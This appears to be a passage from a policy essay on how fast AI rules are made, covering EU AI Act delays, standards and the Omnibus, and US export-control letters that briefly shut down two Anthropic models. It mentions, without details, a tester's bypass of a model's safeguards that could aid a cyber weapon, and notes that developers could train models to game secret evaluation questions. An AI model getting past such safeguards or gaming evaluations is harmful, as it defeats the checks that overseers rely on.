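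A law adopted in the autumn of 2022 would have contained at most a promise to deal with general-purpose AI later. It might also have lacked two bans that were not in the proposal, one on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and one on inferring employees' emotions at work.

This is one of the better arguments for slow lawmaking, but it depends partly on luck. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still being negotiated. If it had appeared in 2025, three years of negotiation would have produced a law with far fewer rules that addressed it. The EU could also have passed a narrower law early and amended it, since it later amended the Act in under eight months. But those amendments mostly relaxed duties, as many governments wanted. France, Germany and Italy could more easily have blocked a separate law imposing new duties on model developers, because they could have done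 so without losing the rest of the Act.

### Why the duties start later

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its bans applied only from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk AI were to follow in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices in August 2027.

There are good reasons for a phase-in. A company that sells recruiting software has to document its training data, keep logs and let a person overrule the results. If these duties had applied the day after publication, the company would have had to break the law or withdraw the product. Governments also needed time to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Fagan's work on timing rules suggests that legislators will also accept a burden more readily if it starts later.

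Phase-in periods also give opponents a second chance to fight the rules. Before a duty starts, companies can estimate what it will cost them, but nobody has benefited from it yet. The legislators who negotiated the law may also have left office. Voters elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024, three months after the old one approved the Act, and the next Commission made competitiveness a priority.

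### Standards that took longer than the law

The Act often sets a goal without giving a measurable threshold. For example, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU has written many product laws this way since 1985, leaving the details to technical standards. For AI, CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are responsible for writing those standards.

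The European Commission described the standard-setting process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, a committee drafts it, and outsiders can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission then checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet the law's requirements, which is harder for a small business.

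According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. Even if the standards had been ready by then, companies would have had almost no time to apply them before the duties began.

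CEN and CENELEC adopted the first harmonised standard, on how a company organises its quality checks, on July 12, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026)). The Commission announced the reference in the Official Journal on October 19 (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). That was about 41 months after the request, compared with the 39 months the Act itself took from proposal to publication.

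Part of the delay arose because many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard. The newsletter adamleonsmith also cites the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse group, and requirements that no international standard had covered before.

Some of the delay prevented mistakes. The Commission considered whether companies could use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, and concluded that its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. Broadly, the standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company could have managed risks to its objectives well while its software unfairly rejected disabled applicants. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been quick, but clearly a mistake. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed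 all the committee's drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to develop the standards faster. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This keeps the enquiry but makes it less useful, since companies may rely on a flawed first version for years before the next one arrives.

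If suitable standards don't arrive, the Act also lets the Commission bypass the committee and write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. It valued the consensus behind standards, but with six months left before the deadline, that choice made a postponement much more likely.

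### The Code of Practice

The EU wanted detailed guidance for general-purpose models sooner than a standards committee could deliver it, so the Act called for a Code of Practice by May 2025. Drafting began on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and advocacy groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote three public drafts and a final version. The Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

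| | Standards for high-risk systems | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | A committee with members from more than 20 countries | Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| How they settled disagreements | Consensus | The chairs decided after comments |
| Time to first final text | About 38 months from the request | About 9 months from the first meeting |
| Legal effect | Regulators presume compliance | Signatories can use it to show compliance, but without that presumption |
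| Main capture concern | Companies may dominate a largely private process | Developers had better access and could refuse to sign |

The Code was faster mainly because the chairs could decide without everyone's agreement. It also had less legal force and affected fewer companies.

The Code's safety chapter is similar to the hypothetical American reporting duty. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and test results around the time they release the model. They must report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act's duties still apply to it.

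The Code was written quickly, which left some of its text unclear. One commitment requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and a checklist for this commitment in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out. Having the commitment a year earlier seems worth the initial lack of clarity, because developers could start with an imperfect division of responsibility and improve it. A vague rule about when to withdraw a model would be riskier.

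### Who influenced the details

The advocacy group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the standards committee. In January 2025 the group had counted 55% of the committee's 143 members as working for companies or consultancies. The Commission replied by citing a later questionnaire, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right if some of the independents are consultants with undisclosed clients.

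The Commission couldn't check this because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It argued that industry naturally has a central role in work that needs technical knowledge and that companies will use. It also pointed out that the EU funds groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses, and that the small-business group leads the committee's work on risk and quality management. But the number of seats is a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years and few charities can afford to.

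The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised concerns that the public lacked access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The Commission argued that drafts aren't yet law and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the work and reviews its substance, but she suggested ways to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Her inquiry ended sixteen months after the complaint and a month after the first standard gained legal effect.

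The drafts of the Code were public, so its critics could be more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory and another group, LobbyControl, objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers always had to assess to a list of optional ones, and some of the MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested. Developers also had an advantage that lobbyists in standards committees lack, because signing was voluntary and the chairs knew that a Code all developers refused to sign would be nearly worthless.

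Neither process proves capture, but outsiders could compare successive drafts of the Code and ask who had wanted each change. The standards process was slower and also harder to watch, because outsiders usually saw a text only once the committee had nearly finished it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. The duties for general-purpose models started on time in August, but on November 19 the Commission proposed a package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone the high-risk duties.

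National leaders, as well as companies, asked for lighter rules. A Council statement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the package to the leaders' call in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution", which followed reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's economy. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which enacted the Omnibus, legislators gave more practical reasons, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Both delays were real, but the institutions and governments that used them to justify a postponement were largely responsible for them.

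Parliament approved the Omnibus on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

| Duty | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
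| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the Act | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as recruiting software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
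| High-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Under that plan, companies on the standards committee might have gained time by working slowly. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. They also rejected the Commission's proposal to drop the public register of systems whose developers claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. Seven months of scrutiny therefore improved the postponement, at least for people who wanted the Act to work.

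The Commission had prepared the proposal quickly, without a full impact assessment. Eight days after the proposal was published, Euronews (2025) reported that the Ombudsman had found maladministration in how the Commission reopened laws on sustainability, agriculture and migration in response to outside lobbying. That finding didn't cover the AI Act, but it makes the Commission's account of its motives harder to accept without further evidence.

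For some products the delay will be permanent. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market at the start date unless its design later changes significantly. If a company releases recruiting software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting those duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI products change often, so the exemption may matter less than it appears, but it gives companies a reason to release early and avoid significant design changes.

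The postponement also penalised companies that had prepared on time, since their slower competitors saved money. Some companies will now doubt the December 2027 date too and, as Fagan and Khan's model would predict, do less to prepare for it.

The Omnibus changed little for frontier safety, though. The general-purpose duties stayed on schedule, and enforcement of the Act began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission could then fine model developers, a year after their duties had started. The harm from recruiting software depends mostly on how many employers use it and how unfair it is, and there is little reason to expect that harm to double every few months. The EU therefore postponed the part of the Act where waiting probably does less harm, although applicants whom such software wrongly rejects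 in the meantime won't get another chance at those jobs.

### What the Commission can update by itself

Some of the Act's details will go out of date, as the American proposal's computing threshold did. The Commission can change certain parts through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that needs no vote in Parliament or the Council. Either can block it by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by three more. A delegated act therefore takes effect if neither of them acts, whereas an ordinary proposal fails if either never votes on it.

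The Commission can use this power to:

- change the threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk, or add benchmarks and other indicators to it
- add, change or remove high-risk uses within the areas that the Act already lists
- update what developers must document about their models.

The Commission can respond if developers start getting dangerous capabilities from less training. It can also designate a single model as posing a systemic risk even if the model falls below the Act's training-compute threshold.

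Only new legislation can change the Act's definitions, its bans or the list of areas where a use can count as high-risk. According to Verfassungsblog, Parliament wanted in 2023 to let the Commission change the areas too, but the final Act didn't allow it. The Commission could probably add tenant-screening software as a high-risk use, because access to essential services is on the list, but probably not AI companions for teenagers.

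This limit makes sense because a delegated act can weaken protection as easily as strengthen it, for instance by raising the threshold so that fewer models count as posing a systemic risk. If the Commission could also rewrite the bans, companies would need to persuade only one institution to remove them.

But the limit slows the response to new harms. Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's model Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. The Commission had no power to add a ban, so legislators put one into the Omnibus, which they were already negotiating. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. It would probably have taken longer without a suitable law under negotiation.

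Powers to update rules also help only if somebody uses them. For *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), 29 European experts answered questions in 2024 about how to keep AI rules from going out of date. They broadly agreed that implementation and enforcement would matter more than a law's scope or technical details. Hardly any came from industry, and they answered before most of the Act applied, but the delay in the standards has since supported their view.

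The most serious gap for frontier safety may be in the definitions. The duties for general-purpose models apply only to models "placed on the market", which roughly means made available in the EU. If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own researchers and never builds a product on it, those duties probably don't apply, and the Commission can't extend them with a delegated act.

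## Fast routes that skip the usual steps

The European Commission would need a new law before it could regulate a model its developer has never put on the market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two models off the market worldwide with a single letter. The department had published no proposal, taken no comments and set no public standard for when a model is too dangerous to sell.

American officials have several lawful ways to act this fast. Some are exceptions to the ordinary procedure for making regulations, and others come from national security laws.

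### Exceptions to the ordinary procedure

An executive order needs only the President's signature, but it mostly binds the government. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that an order can't create penalties or a licensing regime for companies unless a statute already provides that power. President Truman ran into this limit in 1952. That April, he ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court struck the order down eight weeks later.

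The Administrative Procedure Act also lets an agency skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to think the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. If the Commerce Department learned that a model already on sale could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could probably use this exemption to issue a rule within days, provided some statute gave it power over the model. The fast pace of change in AI probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because courts read "good cause" narrowly. They are also sceptical of agencies whose own delay caused the urgency.

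In January 2012 the EPA claimed good cause, a shortcut meant for emergencies, to issue a rule that let makers of truck engines pay a penalty instead of meeting a pollution limit. In practice the rule helped one company, Navistar, which was running out of the credits that had allowed it to sell engines over the limit. Its competitors sued. In June the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, finding that the only emergency was the threat to Navistar's "bottom line".

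Another exemption covers rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Courts usually don't accept a foreign connection alone and look for further evidence, such as a sign that public debate over the rule would damage relations with another country.

An agency that uses either exemption often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. In principle, this removes the wait but keeps the scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of their major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. In a sample of 123 such rules, agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77, and on 26 of those they never responded. When they did respond, they often improved the rule. Late comments can therefore still catch mistakes, but an agency has less reason to read them once its rule is in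 force.

### Letters to a single company

Export controls allow the fastest route. Commerce can require a licence for some exports by informing a company that they carry an unacceptable risk. It can do this privately, in an "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public restrictions have often followed. In August 2022, Commerce used letters to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence, six weeks before it published a rule.

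The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes this possible. It exempts most export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for notice and comment, and from its provisions letting courts set aside arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court repeated an older comparison of the second argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. A judge therefore can't readily examine whether the government's reasons for an export letter fit the evidence, although Judge Lin could do so for the Pentagon's supply chain label.

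Congress had sensible reasons for the exemption. The evidence often comes from spies, and foreign buyers can learn from a public proposal what to stockpile. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. In Fagan and Khan's model, people who expect a law take precautions that make it more effective, but buyers who expect an export ban weaken it by stockpiling.

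The Act kept some checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications. The Act also calls for agencies to consult each other and for the public to have a chance to comment before Commerce adds an "emerging" technology to the controls. Part of the dispute was whether those checks applied in June 2026.

### Nineteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, with unusual hacking abilities. In May, President Trump considered an executive order on voluntary reporting but postponed it, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. On June 2 he signed a slimmer order.

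*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order stated that this part of it did not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

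Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce. It required a licence before any foreign national could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later filed to obtain the government's records, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

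On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

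The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the models were. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards, which exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government had known about those flaws before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

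Other accounts complicate both stories. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. A single-source report said officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that evaluation.

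### What the missing steps would have added

Anthropic's main objection was that its competitors' models could do the same things. Answering it requires a published standard, and Hoefer describes two that Commerce might have used. If the standard is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, Anthropic's argument matters a great deal. If it is only whether the model has a sensitive capability, the argument is irrelevant and Commerce could restrict almost any frontier model. Commerce could publish a standard without revealing secret tests. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified.

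Commerce also gave few reasons. Its letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the restrictions applied to every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce never said which military uses the models enabled. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give Commerce the power to control remote access. If Commerce had been required to explain its change of position publicly, it would have had to address this history.

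Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to. The ban covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein warned three days later that this might lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem. The second letter removed that restriction for Mythos, two weeks after the first imposed it. Including those researchers looks like a mistake made in haste, and another department could probably have caught it in an afternoon.

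The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to settle. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain label. Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. These facts are consistent with spite, but also with a real danger in a model from a company that officials disliked. The motive would have mattered less if the rule had applied to all developers.

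Finally, nobody had a clear way to appeal. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, which probably left the court little to decide. Commerce can therefore still use the theory that access to a model is an export in a future letter.

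Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress noticed these gaps and sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what standard he had used, whether he had tested other models against it, and whether Commerce had followed the Act's procedure for emerging technologies.

### Why speed might have been right

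If Sacks was right about the danger, a comment period would have been absurd, because it would have alerted hackers to a hole in the safeguards while the model stayed online for thirty days. Hoefer adds that a government can't call back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticises the administration's AI policy, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

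The action was also at least partly reversible, because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled and could switch them back on. In the earlier worked example, a rule that is easy to undo needs no review beforehand.

But businesses lost a tool without warning, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown as a reason for countries not to rely on a single option. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shutdown cost $50 million a day, or $950 million over nineteen days, and that a serious cyberattack would cost $100 billion. The shutdown would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an attack by about one percentage point. That seems plausible if Sacks was right. If Anthropic was right, the reduction was close to zero, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead.

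The need for speed justifies the Friday evening letter better than it justifies what followed. Commerce could have cut off access on June 12 and published an unclassified summary of its reasons the next week, without revealing how to get past the safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

On June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

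OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step, and a delay of about two weeks is small. The delay gave organisations that defend important systems some time with the model before attackers got it. That may have been worthwhile because the model could find new software flaws.

It is less clear how voluntary the delay was. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already concluded that the June order amounted to involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached much the same view.

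A request is also harder to check than an order. It is hard to challenge in court because the company formally agreed to it. The developer may prefer to stay quiet to keep officials friendly, and the customers and researchers left without early access have no decision to challenge. De Mooy counted roughly a hundred organisations with early access under this informal process, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

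### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, eight weeks after the President ordered it, but then declined to publish it. By comparison, Cato found that major rules took a median of thirteen months.

Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it didn't clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's employees may have only limited access to it. If their access is limited, the framework would restrict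 some in-house use of unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act probably doesn't.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. This spares open-weight developers some work, but they fear that customers will prefer models the government has approved.

The companies the framework covers helped to shape it and have seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting in early August, while developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. When the EPA writes a rule, the public can comment after industry's informal contacts with the agency, but here those contacts were the whole process. The companies didn't necessarily write weak rules for themselves, but outsiders can't find out whether they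 did.

Protect Democracy asked for the text of the government's AI testing framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. In mid-September a White House office released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of that release. On October 30 the government withheld all thirty records it had found, sixty pages in total, despite a September agreement described in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the records included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

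The government cited an exemption for classified information, among others, to withhold that document. Yet in early August an unnamed official had defended the secrecy by saying that not everything unclassified needs broadcasting, which suggested the document was unclassified. Perhaps parts of it are classified, such as the threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. Agencies normally release whatever they can separate from the secret parts, but the government said nothing could be separated.

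Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do well on them, and a foreign government could learn from them what American officials fear most. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review may last, who decides, or whether a developer can appeal. Protect Democracy says it wants only unclassified terms like these.

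Secrecy also makes the framework less useful for safety. Within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Other developers can now test for the same failure, but they can't tell whether the government's review covers it.

### How other fast measures fared

Officials had used shortcuts for AI before June 2026. The table lists the main measures and what became of them.

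| Measure | Legal form | Took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips for China | Interim final rule | October 2022 | Commerce closed a large loophole a year later and kept the basic controls |
| President Biden's AI order | Executive order | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it after fifteen months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | January 2025, with most duties due in May | Commerce announced its rescission two days before those duties began |
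| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | "Is informed" letter | April 2025 | The administration agreed to grant licences three months later |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Is informed" letter | June 2026 | Commerce lifted them after eighteen days |
| Controls on remote access to chips | Interim final rule | November 2026 | Still in force in early December |

The 2022 chip controls contained an error that a comment period might have caught. They covered only chips that combined high computing power with a very fast connection to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its banned chip with a slower connection, and later the H800. Chinese companies bought large numbers of these chips before the Commerce Department rewrote the rule in October 2023 to cover both. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

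Publishing a proposal first might still have been worse, because Chinese companies would have had several months to stockpile the best chips, whereas the loophole let them buy slightly weaker ones for a year. Commerce's bigger mistake was taking almost a year to fix a problem that Nvidia had made obvious within weeks. An agency that issues a rule before taking comments needs to be able to correct it nearly as quickly.

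The Diffusion Rule was far more ambitious. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could buy none. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office and gave companies four months before most of its requirements applied. In April, seven Republican senators asked the new administration to withdraw the rule, and on May 13 Commerce said it would.

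Commerce abandoned the rule as informally as it had adopted it. The department promised a formal notice of rescission and a simpler replacement. More than a year later, Mayer Brown still said the administration had a policy of not enforcing the rule, although Harvard Law Review says Commerce rescinded it. If Mayer Brown is right, a future administration might be able to start enforcing the rule with little warning.

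The November 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies that use American chips in foreign data centres without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the licence requirement applies to the chip, the rule seems to avoid the hardest legal question about the June letter, whether access over the internet is an export. The rule has not been in force long enough to judge whether it works, and commenters may still find a loophole like the one in 2022.

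### Whether quick measures are also undone quickly

Four of the six measures in the table were gone or much weaker within fifteen months, which suggests that when one official can act quickly, another can reverse the action just as quickly. But slow measures fail too, as Colorado's AI Act and Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal did. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of speed from the effect of a change of president.

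The chip controls survived the same change of president that ended the AI order and the Diffusion Rule. Both parties wanted to keep the best chips from China, and by January 2025 Nvidia had been designing products around the controls for two years. Hardly anyone had adapted to the Diffusion Rule. Patashnik found that earlier reforms also tended to last when people had adapted to them.

Parts of a quick measure can also outlast it. The 2023 order's computing threshold remains in three states' laws. Commerce set up an AI safety institute to help carry out the order, and the Trump administration kept the institute under a new name. Kessler named this office when Congress asked him who had assessed the risks of Anthropic's models.

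Other quick programmes depend on slower institutions. The June order had called for a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, and the administration launched it in July 2026 as GOLD EAGLE. It appears to rely on a 2015 statute that shields companies from liability when they share such information. That protection had lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress had since renewed it only for short periods.

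A restriction that may be wrong is better if it is easy to undo. If Commerce had needed notice and comment to lift the June controls, Fable 5 might have stayed offline into 2027. A temporary order to halt a model should be easy to end once the developer has fixed the problem.

An executive order is a poor way to provide lasting protection, because developers will do little to prepare for a duty they expect the next president to cancel. The government could use the 2023 order to collect information about dangerous models only while President Biden was in office, though the dangers continued after he left.

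Officials' reasons for reversing a decision also matter. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, saying it might end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it agreed to license the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Lifting the restriction was right if it was a mistake, but if the chips were dangerous in April, sharing the revenue did not make them safer.

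## Ways to keep the checks and shorten the delay

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect within hours, while the 2024 reporting proposal never took effect. Several designs fall between them. Most keep the scrutiny but change its timing, so that people debate a rule before anyone needs it or examine it once it is in force.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Congress can pass a rule that stays dormant until something measurable happens. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest such "if-then commitments" for AI. For example, a statute could require a developer to check its customers' identities within a week if two independent laboratories find that its model helps novices finish a dangerous lab procedure they couldn't finish with a search engine. Congress would hold its hearings in a calm year, biologists could criticise the test, and the duty would cost nothing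 until a model failed it. (The courts would probably be less help beforehand, because judges usually refuse to hear a challenge to a rule that doesn't yet affect anyone.)

Stock exchanges use automatic triggers to stop a panic. American exchanges halt trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020 without officials having to meet. China introduced a rule in January 2016 that closed its exchanges for the day after a 7% fall, but it failed. The exchanges closed on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that night. A developer that sees its next model approaching a trigger would have a similar reason to release it early.

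A trigger can also fire too late. Since 1991 American law has required bank regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that these steps hadn't prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank is often in serious trouble before its capital drops. Training computation could be a similarly poor warning sign for AI. A trigger based on a developer's own tests gives the developer a reason not to run them, so outside laboratories would have to do the testing, ideally with more than one kind of test.

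Congress can also use a trigger to end a provision. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill's limits on state laws would survive if a court struck down the federal duties meant to replace those laws. One more sentence could make the limits lapse in that case.

### Definitions that an agency can change

A statute can impose a duty and leave an agency to decide whom it covers. Winter and Bullock favour this for the term "frontier model", because an agency can revise a regulation without assembling a new coalition in Congress. They cite SB 1047's fixed cost threshold as one cautionary example. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that the bill starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations but allows adjustments by rule. Congress would still set the duty, and the public could normally comment on each adjustment.

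Legislators have to delegate the right part, though. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's AI Act applies to models rather than to the companies that make them, and its regulator can't change that. As a result, it is often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one to which separate duties apply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead. Ball argues that developers change their models almost weekly, and that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models although these were clearly at the frontier. A definition based on the company could also cover models that it uses only in-house.

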